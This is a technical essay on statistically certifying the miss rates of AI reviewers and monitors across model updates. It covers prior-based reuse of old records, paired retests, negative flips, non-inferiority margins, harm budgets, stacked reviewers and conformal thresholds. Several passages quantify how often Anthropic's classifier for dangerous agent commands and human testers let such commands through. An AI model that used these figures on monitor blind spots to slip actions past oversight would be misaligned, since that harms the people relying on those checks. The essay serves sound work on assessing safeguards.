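Ten catches rule out a reviewer that misses everything. The least favourable prior then assigns the 11 per cent probability to a miss rate of about 9.6 per cent, which is high but leaves a 37 per cent chance of catching ten defects in a row. After 1,000 catches, this rate falls to about 0.2 per cent, so the doubt adds very little to the result.

The worst case never falls below 0.001, however long the clean run. The assessor has said that the old rate is probably at most 0.001 and that the new version is probably no worse, so both rates could be exactly 0.001. The old record helps greatly during the first few catches, but after about 1,000 catches the new version's own record supports an equally low figure. Beyond that, the method gives a more pessimistic answer than ignoring the old version would.

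Few AI reviewers could meet the first condition, because being 99 per cent sure that the old version's miss rate is at most 0.1 per cent takes about 4,600 catches without a miss, starting from the same uniform prior. The 300 catches in the earlier example justify 95 per cent confidence in a rate of at most 1 per cent. If we are again 90 per cent confident that the new version is no worse, its worst-case expected miss rate would be 16 per cent before any new tests and 1.1 per cent after it made 50 catches without a miss. Without the old record, the same 50 catches would give an expected rate of 1.9 per cent. After about 100 new catches, the old record would no longer help.

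Littlewood and colleagues show that the floor disappears if the assessor also assigns some probability to the old system being perfect. With a 50 per cent chance of perfection and the same two beliefs, the worst-case rate falls to 0.00004 after 10,000 successes. Believing that perfection is possible may be defensible for simple shutdown software, but it is much harder to defend for a neural network that reads arbitrary code or medical images.

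### Why the old distribution is too optimistic a prior

Littlewood and colleagues prove that using an assessor's beliefs about the old version's miss rate as the prior for the new one is optimistic once the new version starts passing tests, even if the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse. The assessor might think this prior is cautious because it treats the two versions as only equally good.

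For example, suppose that the old version's miss rate is either 0.1 or 10 per cent, with equal probability. If the new version has the same two possible rates and catches 50 defects in a row, the higher rate is nearly ruled out and the expected miss rate falls to 0.15 per cent. Now suppose instead that the update reduces a 10 per cent rate to 2 per cent but leaves a 0.1 per cent rate unchanged. The new version is still certainly no worse than the old one, and its expected miss rate before testing is lower. But a reviewer that misses 2 per cent of defects has a 36 per cent chance of catching 50 in a row, so the same test result is much weaker evidence against the higher rate. The expected miss rate after 50 catches is now 0.63 per cent, about four times as high as in the first case.

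Improvement can turn a bad reviewer, which a test would quickly expose, into a mediocre one that often passes. Using the old version's distribution as the prior ignores this. In one of Littlewood and colleagues' examples, the old system has an expected failure rate of 0.001 and the new one is certainly no worse. After 100,000 successes by the new system, its worst-case expected failure rate is 0.000026, about three times what the old distribution would give.

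### When more old successes require more new tests

Salako and colleagues then studied how confident an assessor can be that the new version's rate is below a given limit. They found that a longer clean record for the old version at first reduces the new testing required, but eventually increases it.

Their formula can be applied to an AI reviewer. Suppose the assessor is 90 per cent sure, for each version, that its miss rate is at most 0.01 per cent, and 95 per cent sure that the new version is no worse than the old one. The table shows how many defects the new version must then catch in a row for the assessor to be 95 per cent sure that its miss rate is at most 1 per cent.

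| Old catches without a miss | New catches needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 81 |
| 100 | 44 |
| 460 | 17 |
| 1,000 | 22 |
| 5,000 | 62 |
| 10,000 | 112 |

An assessor who held the same 90 per cent belief about the new version but ignored the old one would need 76 catches, far fewer than the usual 299, because the belief is already so favourable. With 10,000 old successes, taking the old version into account therefore raises the number of catches needed.

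The explanation is the 5 per cent chance that the new version is worse than the old one. In the worst case, all of that probability falls on one combination, in which the old version is almost perfect and the new version's miss rate is just above the limit. Each success by the old version makes this combination more plausible, because it makes an almost perfect old version more plausible. Only successes by the new version make the combination less plausible.

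Salako and colleagues expect readers to object that experience would not usually support such a belief. They reply that the assessor's stated beliefs do not exclude it, so the assessor should check whether the available evidence supports a further belief that would exclude it. Discarding old successes to get a better answer would be a mistake, since the successes themselves are not evidence against the new version.

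The result also depends heavily on how confident the assessor is that the new version is no worse than the old one. If the old version had 100 catches, the new version would need no tests at 99 per cent confidence, 44 catches at 95 per cent, and 88 at 80 per cent, which is more than if the assessor had ignored the old version. At 100 per cent, old successes count in full. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) reports the same pattern for autonomous vehicles. Even after an old version had driven 69 million safe miles, the new one could need significantly more testing if confidence that it was no worse was 80 per cent.

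More recently, in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) considered an autonomous vehicle that had driven safely in winter and would now drive in summer. Given 90 per cent confidence that summer is no more dangerous, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure replace about 120 summer ones, so each counts as only about an eighth of a summer scenario. They based that confidence on adverse conditions being less common in summer, at 9 per cent of scenarios compared with 14 per cent in winter. This supports the claim that summer is no more dangerous, but it doesn't show why the confidence should be 90 per cent rather than 80 or 99. They left software updates to future work.

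### What supports "no worse" for a retrained model?

The best support for relying on the earlier version's record comes from how the developer made the change. Adding a check that can only flag more cases should not raise the miss rate, and neither should running the old and new versions side by side. Salako and colleagues would still keep a little doubt, because added safety features have occasionally made systems less safe.

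A bug fix is somewhat weaker support. The engineers know which fault they removed, and the rest of the program is unchanged. Fixes do sometimes introduce new faults, so Salako and colleagues recommend basing the level of doubt on how often similar fixes have made things worse. Littlewood and colleagues suggest 50 per cent confidence as a cautious figure for a fix, because programmers succeed more often than not. In the earlier example, this figure would raise the worst-case expected rate to 0.51 before testing, but only to 0.0013 after 1,000 catches.

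Retraining a neural network changes many weights at once, and the developer usually has no list of removed faults to inspect. A new version can catch more defects overall and still miss some that the old one caught, as Anthropic's improved command classifier did. Such a version can still be "no worse", since that refers to the overall miss rate, but the developer cannot argue that its misses are a subset of the old one's.

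The closest case that Salako and colleagues discuss is a replacement built by a better method. They point out that evidence about the method concerns systems in general, so a particular replacement may still be worse than the old system, either because it turned out unusually badly or because the old system turned out unusually well. The second possibility matters for AI reviewers because if a team kept a version for its exceptional results, its successor may well do worse even if the training method has improved. An excellent old record can therefore be a reason to be less confident that the new version is no worse, so the worst-case belief in the previous example is less absurd than it looks.

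The most direct evidence would be a history of updates to the same reviewer. If nine consecutive updates had not raised the miss rate, then under a uniform prior the chance that the tenth would not raise it would be 10/11, or 91 per cent. But at 95 per cent confidence, nine such updates are consistent with up to 28 per cent of updates being harmful. Showing that at most 10 per cent are harmful would take 29 updates without a harmful one, by the same calculation as for 29 defects. The team would also have to measure the miss rate accurately before and after every update, which is difficult because defects are scarce. Better scores on general benchmarks are weaker evidence, because a model can improve at most tasks while getting worse at noticing one kind of error.

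### Which parts of an evaluation survive an update?

Much of the work in an evaluation remains useful even if the old miss rate doesn't apply to the new version. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) uses "projectibility" to mean whether evidence from observed cases justifies a particular claim about unobserved ones. On this view, evaluators need to recheck only the steps in their argument that depend on something the update changed.

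Evaluators can often reuse task definitions, rules for including cases, reference standards and scoring procedures from an earlier version's evaluation. Claims about the model's outputs need new evidence when the model changes materially. Reynolds adds that a shared product name does not establish continuity between versions, and that two models can share training and still behave differently.

In a constructed example, a law firm tests an AI research assistant whose memos lawyers check before use. For one type of request, 1 of 200 checked memos contains a serious defect. The upper bound on the defect rate is 2.35 per cent, below the firm's limit of 3 per cent, so Reynolds classes the claim that checked memos meet the limit as "supported". Authorising the tool is a separate decision that also depends on matters such as cost and confidentiality. Reynolds classes the same claim about a later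 model as "unresolved" because the firm has not tested any of that model's memos, although it has no evidence that the later model is worse.

The table applies this distinction to an AI reviewer.

| Part of the evaluation | After a model update |
|---|---|
| Definition of a defect and its severity grades | Still valid |
| Cases that people have confirmed as defective | Still defective, so usable as test cases unless developers trained the new version on them |
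| Estimate of prevalence | Still valid while the incoming work stays the same |
| Procedure for deciding whether the reviewer caught an error | Reusable, after checking that it handles the new version's style of output |
| Measured miss rate and false alarm rate | Needs new evidence |
| Evidence about how well people catch the reviewer's mistakes | Needs checking if the new version makes different mistakes |

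The last row applies even when the people and their instructions have not changed, because a new model can change the share of errors they catch. Reynolds describes how a better model might invent fewer citations, which lawyers easily notice, but more often omit an important case, which is harder to notice. The lawyers would then catch a smaller share of the new model's errors.

The confirmed defective cases are the most valuable part of an earlier version's record to keep, because they take many reviews to collect. A new version can review all of them on the day of its release.

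## What does running the new version on old cases show?

Running both versions of a reviewer on the same confirmed defects shows which defects only the new version catches and which only the old one catches. This paired retest is quick, and it measures the effect of an update more precisely than testing each version on different defects. How the old cases got into the archive determines whether the retest also puts a limit on the new version's miss rate.

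### From lost catches to a bound

The assessor keeps every confirmed defect, along with everything the reviewer saw at the time, and runs both versions on it. Some defects will be gains, which only the new version catches, and some will be losses, which only the old version catches. The rest don't affect the comparison, because both versions catch them or both miss them. It follows that

new miss rate = old miss rate − share gained + share lost

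where both shares are shares of all defects. Leaving out the gains can only make the right-hand side larger, so

new miss rate ≤ old miss rate + share lost

Unlike the methods for carrying over an old record, this inequality doesn't require a prior belief that the update was an improvement, but all three quantities must describe the same mix of defects.

If the archive is a random sample of defects, the assessor can ignore the inequality and count the new version's misses. The inequality helps when the cases used to bound the old version's miss rate are no longer available. Suppose the old version caught all 300 defects in a random sample, but the team later had to delete those files. The team still has a random sample of 1,000 defects that the old version caught in ordinary use, and the new version catches all of them.

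The assessor splits the permitted 5 per cent chance of error equally between the two terms, so each bound holds with 97.5 per cent confidence. At that level, finding no misses in n cases gives an upper bound of about 3.7/n on the miss rate. The old version's miss rate is at most 1.2 per cent, and the new version misses at most 0.37 per cent of the defects that the old one caught. Those newly missed defects are also at most 0.37 per cent of all defects, so adding the two bounds gives a miss rate for the new version of at most 1.6 per cent. If the new version had missed 5 of the 1,000, the bound would be 2.4 per cent.

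The bound grows if the assessor adds a term for every update. After five updates, each with a clean retest on 1,000 catches, it would be 4.0 per cent. Comparing the latest version directly with the one originally certified would keep it at 1.6 per cent, provided that nobody had used the test cases to tune the new version. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) studies bio-creep, the gradual decline in performance that repeated approvals can allow. In its simulations, bio-creep occurred regularly under policies that did not control the error rate.

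### Two versions, the same 937 cancers

Larsen and colleagues ran versions 1.7 and 2.1 of the Transpara software on the same 117,709 Norwegian screening examinations. The table shows how many cancers each version gave the top risk score of 10.

| | Cancers found at screening | Interval cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Top score from both versions | 631 | 66 |
| Top score only from 2.1 (gained) | 58 | 23 |
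| Top score only from 1.7 (lost) | 11 | 24 |
| Top score from neither | 37 | 87 |
| Total | 737 | 200 |
| Change in the share with the top score | +6.4 percentage points | −0.5 percentage points |
| 95 per cent interval for the change | +4.2 to +8.5 | −7.2 to +6.2 |

The intervals come from a standard formula for paired data. With b gains and c losses among n cancers, the change is (b − c)/n and its standard error is

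√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

Testing the two versions on separate groups of women would have taken about 1,430 screen-detected cancers in each group, instead of 737 in total, to measure the first change as precisely.

At this threshold, the miss rate for both kinds of cancer combined fell from 21.9 to 17.0 per cent. All of the improvement came from cancers that radiologists had found anyway. For the interval cancers, the data are consistent with either a moderate gain or a moderate loss. The overall figure would therefore mislead a screening programme that wanted the software mainly to catch what its radiologists miss.

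The difference may be partly because many interval cancers leave no visible sign on the screening image. Larsen and colleagues suggest that software may be able to detect at most 33 to 44.5 per cent of them. That limit may be too low, because 113 of the 200, or 56.5 per cent, got the top score of 10 from at least one version. Some of those scores could be due to chance, since each version gives a 10 to about a tenth of all examinations, and the study did not check whether the software had marked the right place.

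The false alarms suggest another explanation. Radiologists had recalled women for further tests after 3,071 examinations that turned out to show no cancer. Version 1.7 gave the top score to 774 of these and version 2.1 to 963, an increase of 24 per cent, while the total number of top scores rose by only 5 per cent. The update seems to have brought the software's judgements closer to the radiologists', including their mistakes. This could happen if the developer trained the software mostly on cancers that radiologists had found, but the study doesn't test this.

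The net change of one understates the importance of the 24 lost interval cancers. In 20 of them, both radiologists had judged the screening images normal, so the old version's score was the only warning at the time. A programme that switched versions would lose those warnings and gain a similar number for other women.

An average does not show such exchanges. *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* describes another product whose accuracy improved after each of two updates during monitoring. The updates also changed the model's architecture and added new types of finding, so it would be useful to know whether the updated product missed any cancers that earlier versions had found.

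### When an improvement makes a good reviewer worse

In the retest of Anthropic's command classifier described earlier, the strengthened version caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed and missed about 2 per cent of those the old version had caught. Apollo Research had withheld these attacks from Anthropic, so the results are better evidence of a general improvement than the overall fall in the miss rate, which also covers attacks Anthropic had used to strengthen the classifier.

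Anthropic does not give the number of withheld attacks, so outsiders cannot calculate a confidence interval for the share of previously caught attacks that the new version misses. If the old version had caught 88 attacks and the new one missed 2 of them, the 95 per cent interval for that share would run from 0.3 to 8 per cent. If the new version had missed 18 of 880, the interval would run from 1.2 to 3.2 per cent.

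Whether an update with these proportions is an improvement depends on the old miss rate. By the earlier calculation, a reviewer that missed 12 per cent of defects would now miss about 8 per cent. But a reviewer that missed only 1 per cent would now miss

0.5 × 1 + 0.02 × 99 = 2.5 per cent

The break-even point is an old miss rate of about 4 per cent. A very good reviewer has few misses left to correct but many catches it could lose, so an assessor who needs a strict limit should look most closely at lost catches.

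### How often do updates lose correct answers?

Machine-learning researchers call a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong a negative flip. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) counts negative flips in five updates of small models with publicly available weights. The table gives the range across the updates.

| Test | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Share of previously correct answers lost |
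|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | −0.6 to +14.2 | 25 to 29 per cent |
| GPQA (multiple choice) | +1.1 to +7.6 | 29 to 47 per cent |
| GSM8K (simpler mathematics) | +3.1 to +35.6 | 3 to 24 per cent |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | +1.8 to +32.0 | 5 to 55 per cent |
| HumanEval (programming) | +1.2 to +18.3 | 10 to 25 per cent |
| MBPP (programming) | +2.2 to +15.0 | 10 to 14 per cent |

Accuracy rose in all but one of these 30 comparisons, yet every update got some questions wrong that the old version had answered correctly. The multiple-choice figures probably exaggerate the problem. The models answered without reasoning first and did little better than chance on GPQA, so many of the lost answers may have been lucky guesses. The models date from 2023 to 2025, and current ones may lose fewer correct answers.

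*The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) studies AI judges, whose task is closer to a reviewer's. Successive versions of several models graded how relevant passages were to search queries, on a scale from 0 to 3. With one set of instructions, losses ranged from 2.3 per cent when Gemini 3.8 Flash replaced 3.7 Flash to 28.0 per cent when GPT-5 Mini replaced GPT-4o Mini. Between two versions of Gemini Flash Lite, accuracy rose by about 5 percentage points even though the newer version lost 5.7 per cent.

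These figures fit the paper's reported accuracy only if they are shares of all judgements, although the paper describes them as shares of the older model's correct judgements. GPT-4o Mini graded about 58 per cent of passages correctly, so its successor misgraded nearly half of those passages, rather than just over a quarter. Some of these new errors may be minor, because a grade that is off by one step counts as fully wrong.

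The losses also depended on the instructions. When the models had to apply a detailed rubric, losses in the move to GPT-5 Mini fell from 28.0 to 11.5 per cent, but losses in the move from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 rose from 4.8 to 11.5 per cent. A retest should therefore use the reviewer's own instructions, since another team's results with the same two models may not apply.

Some differences between the old and new versions' judgements may be random. Yu and colleagues ran the Gemini Flash models three times on part of the data and found that average accuracy barely changed, but individual judgements can change even when the average doesn't. An assessor can measure this random variation by running the old version twice. If the old version misses 2 per cent of the errors it caught the first time, a similar loss by the new version is not evidence that the update did harm.

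*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) lists ways to try to prevent negative flips, such as training the new model to imitate the old one, combining several models, and choosing between the old and new answers case by case. According to *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), adding categories can make flips more likely because it narrows the margins between them. A team that teaches its reviewer to recognise new types of defect should therefore retest it on the old types too.

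Customers who can't retrain a model could send risky cases back to the old version. Sheng and Lu tried this with the riskiest 10 per cent of cases in three examples. Even though they had chosen the warning signal after seeing the results, accuracy fell by 0.3 percentage points in one example, stayed the same in another and rose by 1.8 points in the third. No signal predicted negative flips reliably across tasks and updates.

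### Checking only the disagreements

A team can also run a paired comparison on current work, without an archive. Two versions can differ in accuracy only on cases where their answers differ, so people need to label only those cases. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) applies this idea, which goes back to a statistical test that McNemar published in 1947. In Balachandran's experiments on harmless updates with moderate disagreement, this took a median of 327 labels, compared with 2,906 for labelling cases regardless of disagreement.

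Suppose the old version is the reviewer in the running example, which flags 1,090 of a million cases. The old version alone flags 105 cases, and the new version alone flags 108. People check these 213 cases and find 5 real defects among those only the old version flagged and 8 among those only the new version flagged. The new version therefore missed three fewer defects than the old one. Defects that both versions missed don't affect this difference, so nobody has to count them.

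Balachandran also shows how to approve some updates without any labels. If the two versions disagree on less than 1 per cent of cases, accuracy cannot have fallen by more than 1 percentage point, and 56 per cent of the harmless updates passed this test. The test is dangerous when defects are rare. In the running example, a new version that passed every case would disagree with the reviewer on only 0.11 per cent of cases, so it would be approved despite catching no defects. The assessor needs to limit the share of defects lost, which requires a large enough sample of defects that the old version caught. Three million cases would contain about 270 of these. If the new version lost none of them, the assessor could conclude with 97.5 per cent confidence that it loses at most 1.4 per cent.

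### What an archive leaves out

An archive contains only defects that someone found, and how they were found can limit what a retest can show. If the old version caught all of them, the new version can only match it or do worse. An archive made up entirely of defects that the old version missed can reveal gains but no losses. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives an example of the second kind. A bug had passed several human and automated code reviews, and engineers later ran two models on the changes that introduced it. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had access to the relevant code repositories, while Opus 4.6 did not. This is a gain, but the test could not reveal whether Opus 4.7 misses other bugs that Opus 4.6 would catch.

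The inequality is less vulnerable to this bias because it ignores gains. The share lost depends only on the old version's catches, and a team can collect all of those by checking every flag. The team still has to estimate the old miss rate from a sample that includes the old version's misses, such as a random audit, and do all the checking that requires.

A small archive can also lack the cases that an update affects. Anthropic spent several weeks testing an instruction to make Claude Code less wordy and saw no decline. After the release, one evaluation in a broader set showed a 3 per cent drop, and the company withdrew the instruction. It now plans to run a broad set for every such change, which takes more computing and delays releases.

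The new model may have seen the archive in training. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reported that every frontier model tested could reproduce the original bug fix or details of the problem description for some tasks in a well-known set of programming problems. Models that have seen a problem are more likely to solve it, so a retest may hide a decline in performance that would appear on new work. If a new version caught all 300 defects but had memorised half of them, only 150 would count as evidence, and the upper bound on its miss rate would be 2 per cent instead of 1.

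Keeping the archive private reduces this risk. Using only defects from work written after the model's training data ends is safer, but it leaves far fewer defects to test on.

Archived answers can also be wrong. OpenAI recommended the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro, then estimated in *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* that about 30 per cent of its tasks were broken. If the archive labels sound work as defective, a new version that correctly passes it will appear to miss an error the old version caught. People should therefore recheck every apparent new miss, and a sample of the cases where the versions agree, since both could be wrong.

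Old defects may also differ from those in current work. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) compared more than 500,000 code samples written by people and three AI models. The AI code was simpler and more repetitive, but it contained more unused constructs, leftover debugging code and high-risk security vulnerabilities. An archive of human programmers' bugs would therefore be a poor test for a reviewer that now checks mostly AI-written code. The assessor can record who wrote each case and reweight the results to match the current mix of authors, but there may be too few defects from a new author to give a useful bound.

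Finally, an archive provides weaker evidence each time developers reuse it. *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) explains that each result gives developers information they can use to pass the next test. To certify a miss rate below 1 per cent, one version needs 299 catches without a miss. If ten versions take the same test and developers never learn the results, 528 cases are enough to keep the chance of any wrongful pass below 5 per cent. If developers learn whether each version passed before the next is tested, the calculation must allow for 2^10 possible sequences of results, and the number rises to 988.

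These corrections can require more cases than necessary. Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) point out in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* that the standard correction is too conservative when most changes are beneficial or the versions are very similar, and they propose methods that account for the similarity. None of the three sample sizes above is large enough if developers see which defects the reviewer missed and train the next version on them. Those defects are useful for development, but the assessor needs new ones for the next certificate.

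## What can be certified when a low miss rate cannot?

An assessor with too few defects to certify a low miss rate may still be able to certify that the AI reviewer is no worse than the current one, that the expected harm from its misses stays within a budget, that two reviewers together miss very little, or that the reviewer sends nearly all defects to a person. These claims are not always easier to support. Some require far more defects than the 299, all caught, needed to certify a miss rate below 1 per cent.

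### No worse than the present reviewer

In a non-inferiority test, the assessor chooses a margin, the largest deterioration they would accept, and certifies the new reviewer if the evidence rules out anything worse. The MASAI trial used a margin of 20 per cent more interval cancers. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues chose it by weighing interval cancers against radiologists' workload, which AI support cut by 44 per cent in their interim analysis (*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*). At the control group's rate, a 20 per cent increase would mean about 35 more interval cancers per 100,000 women. The final results are consistent with an increase of up to 28, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

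Statistics cannot determine whether that is a fair exchange for the radiologists' time. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) wants drug companies to justify a margin on both clinical and statistical grounds, and its guideline says no rule can cover every clinical situation.

The evidence needed depends mainly on the number of misses. Suppose two reviewers each check the same number of defective cases, and miss *a* and *b* of them. If misses are rare, the upper end of the 95 per cent interval for the ratio of their miss rates is about

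(a/b) × e^(1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b))

If both reviewers miss the same number of defective cases, each must miss 232 before this falls below 1.2. The table shows how many defective cases each reviewer must check for an 80 per cent chance of passing if the two are equally good.

| Margin | Both miss 50 per cent | Both miss 10 per cent | Both miss 1 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent more misses | 1,730 | 15,600 | 171,000 |
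| 20 per cent more misses | 470 | 4,250 | 46,800 |
| 50 per cent more misses | 95 | 860 | 9,450 |
| Twice as many misses | 33 | 290 | 3,240 |

When both reviewers are good, showing that one is at most 20 per cent worse than the other takes over 150 times as many defects as certifying a miss rate below 1 per cent from a test with no misses. If both review the same defects and share half of their misses, about 23,600 defects in total would be enough, instead of 46,800 separate defects for each.

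By the same formula, a trial with MASAI's 175 interval cancers would have had about a 23 per cent chance of meeting its margin if the two methods had been equally good. Lång and colleagues expected a trial of 100,000 women to have at least 80 per cent power, so their plan probably assumed that AI support would reduce interval cancers. The trial met its margin because the AI group did have fewer interval cancers.

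It is much easier to certify that an AI reviewer is no worse than the present reviewer when the present reviewer is poor. In Anthropic's study with planted commands, human testers missed 86 per cent of them. If a classifier missed 5 of 10 such commands, the upper bound on its miss rate would be 78 per cent, so ten commands would be enough to certify it as no worse than the testers. The main weakness of this kind of claim is that a certified reviewer can still miss many serious errors, as this classifier would by letting through half of the dangerous commands.

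The claim also depends on which people the assessor compares the reviewer with. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code reject only 3 per cent of its individual permission requests but 39 per cent of its plans. They may well read the plans more carefully, so an AI reviewer that beats them on permission requests could do worse than they do on plans. When Anthropic first published the classifier's 17 per cent miss rate, it called the classifier a substantial improvement for users who would otherwise skip permission checks, but arguably a step backwards for those who check every action carefully.

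A careless test makes a non-inferiority claim easier to support. Suppose the old reviewer misses 10 per cent of defects and the new one misses 20 per cent, but half of the cases labelled defective are actually sound. If both reviewers correctly pass the sound cases, those passes count as misses, and the measured miss rates are 55 and 60 per cent. The new reviewer misses twice as many defects, but its measured miss rate is only 9 per cent higher.

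### A budget for expected harm

Some organisations can tolerate a high miss rate because defects are rare or cheap to put right. The expected harm in a year is

harm = cases reviewed × prevalence × miss rate × harm per miss

and dividing a budget by the other three quantities gives the largest tolerable miss rate. Suppose that the reviewer in the running example handles its million cases in a year, each miss costs $20,000, and the organisation can accept $100,000 of losses. Its 100 defects would cost $2 million if they all got through, so it can tolerate a miss rate of 5 per cent. Certifying that takes 59 catches without a miss.

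The organisation can also turn the calculation round and limit the number of cases to suit the evidence it has.

| Defects caught without a miss | Limit on the miss rate | Cases allowed in a year |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 100 per cent | 50,000 |
| 29 | 10 per cent | 500,000 |
| 59 | 5 per cent | 1,000,000 |
| 299 | 1 per cent | 5,000,000 |

Srivastava (2026), in *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?*, sets volume ceilings in this way. The main example, with invented figures, is a company that uses AI to handle refunds. One refund in 100 is unsafe, each unsafe refund that gets through costs $200, and the company will accept $300,000 of losses a year. Its reviewers can check 600 refunds a day, chosen at random, and catch 85 per cent of the unsafe ones among those. The ceiling is

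0.85 × 600 + 300,000 / (365 × 0.01 × 200) = 510 + 411 = 921 refunds a day

The second term is the number of refunds a day that the company could pay with no review at all. In a pilot with 300 refunds a day, losses would therefore stay within budget even if the reviewers caught nothing, so a successful pilot is no evidence that the company can expand to the 1,644 a day it wants. At 1,644 a day, its reviewers would stop only 31 per cent of unsafe refunds, but the budget requires them to stop 75 per cent.

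The company can also limit the number or size of refunds rather than change how they are reviewed. One of Srivastava's alternative designs, which adds automated checks, would lose $333,033 a year at full volume and so narrowly fail. Limiting it to 1,400 refunds a day would reduce the loss to $283,605. Capping refunds at $100 instead would reduce it to $166,517, assuming the cap halves the cost of each unsafe refund.

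Srivastava credits a reviewer only with the lower confidence bound on its catch rate, and only if testers measured that rate with planted cases under the proposed conditions or can justify applying a result from other conditions. But the framework takes prevalence and the cost of a miss as stated, without testing them. This gap is serious because an error in either affects the result as much as an equal error in the miss rate.

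In the running example, suppose the organisation knows the prevalence only from an audit in which people found 10 defects in 100,000 random cases. If the assessor splits the permitted 5 per cent chance of error equally between prevalence and the miss rate, the upper bound on prevalence is 1.84 in 10,000, which lowers the tolerable miss rate from 5 to 2.7 per cent. The reviewer must then catch 134 defects in a row instead of 59.

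The formula can greatly underestimate the loss if the reviewer tends to miss the most expensive defects. In the earlier example with a rare, expensive type of defect, multiplying the averages gives an expected loss of $1.1 million, but the actual loss was about $90 million. An assessor who knows about the expensive type can give it a separate line in the budget, with its own prevalence, miss rate and cost.

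Limiting the average cost per miss may not be enough, even if the average is correct. An average of $20,000 could mean that one miss in 1,000 costs $20 million and the rest cost nothing. An organisation that could not survive a $20 million loss also needs a limit on the chance of that loss. Srivastava mentions measures of extreme losses as a possible extension but does not include them in the test.

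### Two reviewers in sequence

A second reviewer can check everything the first one passes, so that a defect gets through only if both miss it. If each misses 10 per cent of defects and their misses are independent, together they miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent. If their misses are correlated, the pair's miss rate is

0.1 × 0.1 + correlation × 0.1 × 0.9

With a correlation of 0.3, the pair would miss 3.7 per cent of defects. The second reviewer misses 10 per cent of defects overall, but 37 per cent of those the first reviewer missed. At 0.42, the average error correlation between leading AI models in the study described earlier, the pair would miss 4.8 per cent.

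Assuming that two reviewers miss defects independently would greatly reduce the evidence needed to certify them as a pair. If both reviewers catch the same 36 defects, the assessor can be 95 per cent confident that both have miss rates of at most 10 per cent, and multiplying these limits gives 1 per cent for the pair. But the upper bound calculated directly from the pair's results on those 36 defects is 8 per cent.

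Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2002), in *Assessing the Reliability of Diverse Fault-Tolerant Software-based Systems*, reject the multiplication for two programs written by separate teams, either of which can shut down a dangerous plant. Such programs tend to fail together because some situations are harder than others to program correctly. A particular pair might fail independently, or even fail together less often than independence would predict. But researchers have found no simple way to put an upper limit on the correlation, so the assessor has to test the two programs as one system.

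Recording each program's failures separately adds surprisingly little. In one of their examples, the programs are known to fail on 0.1 and 0.05 per cent of demands. Over 10,000 test demands, one fails 10 times and the other 5 times, never together. An assessor who uses all of this can be 95 per cent sure that the system's failure probability is below 0.018 per cent. If the assessor knows only that the system never failed, the bound is 0.029 per cent. If all five of the second program's failures coincide with failures of the first, the fuller record gives a more pessimistic answer than the count of system failures alone.

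Treating the individual failure rates as exactly known can even produce a paradox. If neither program fails during the test, the median estimate of the system's failure probability rises from 0.025 to 0.042 per cent. With both rates fixed, the only possible explanation for the lack of failures is that the programs tend to fail on the same demands, which leaves fewer demands on which either one fails.

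For an AI reviewer, the most useful figure is how many of the first reviewer's misses a second reviewer catches. In Anthropic's study, the testers blocked 13.6 per cent of all the dangerous commands, but only 6 of the 116 (5 per cent) that the classifier allowed. Adding a human check after the classifier would have cut the miss rate only from 11.0 to 10.4 per cent. The correlation between the testers' misses and the classifier's was just 0.09, so even a correlation this small can remove most of a weak second reviewer's value. Srivastava's framework allows for this by giving no credit for a second stage unless it was measured on cases the first stage missed, or the two stages were tested together.

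Adding a second reviewer does not change the 299 defects that must be caught in a row to certify a 1 per cent limit on the miss rate, but it makes passing a test more likely. A pair that misses 3.7 per cent of defects has a 34 per cent chance of catching 29 in a row, compared with 5 per cent for either reviewer alone. The pair also raises more false alarms, nearly twice as many if the two reviewers seldom flag the same sound cases. Letting the second reviewer overrule the first one's flags, as in Claude Code's two-stage classifier, would reduce false alarms, but it may add misses and cannot remove any.

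### Escalating when the reviewer is unsure

If a reviewer gives each case a suspicion score, an assessor can choose the threshold above which cases go to a person. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give a rule for this that makes no assumption about how the scores are distributed. The assessor collects *n* confirmed defects, called the calibration sample, and chooses the highest threshold for which

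(defects below the threshold + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ limit

For a 1 per cent limit, the left-hand side can be low enough only if n is at least 99. With 99 defects, the threshold must be no higher than the lowest score among them. The next defect from the same source is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100, so the chance that it scores lower than all the others is 1 in 100. With 199 defects, one can score below the threshold, and with 299, two can. With fewer than 99, the method uses its most cautious setting, which sends every case to a person.

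The rule needs only a third of the usual 299 defects because it limits the miss rate on average over all the calibration samples the assessor might have drawn. Some samples happen to contain no low-scoring defects, which makes the threshold too high. With 99 defects, the true miss rate exceeds 1 per cent for 37 per cent of samples and 2 per cent for 14 per cent. The assessor can be 95 per cent confident only that the miss rate is below 3 per cent, as under the rule of three.

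Angelopoulos and colleagues' own results show this variation. They set thresholds for software that outlines growths in images of the gut, aiming to miss at most 10 per cent of each growth on average. They repeated the test over 1,000 random divisions of the data, and the average share missed in each division had a mean of 9.87 per cent and a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If these averages were roughly normally distributed, about 45 per cent of the divisions exceeded the limit.

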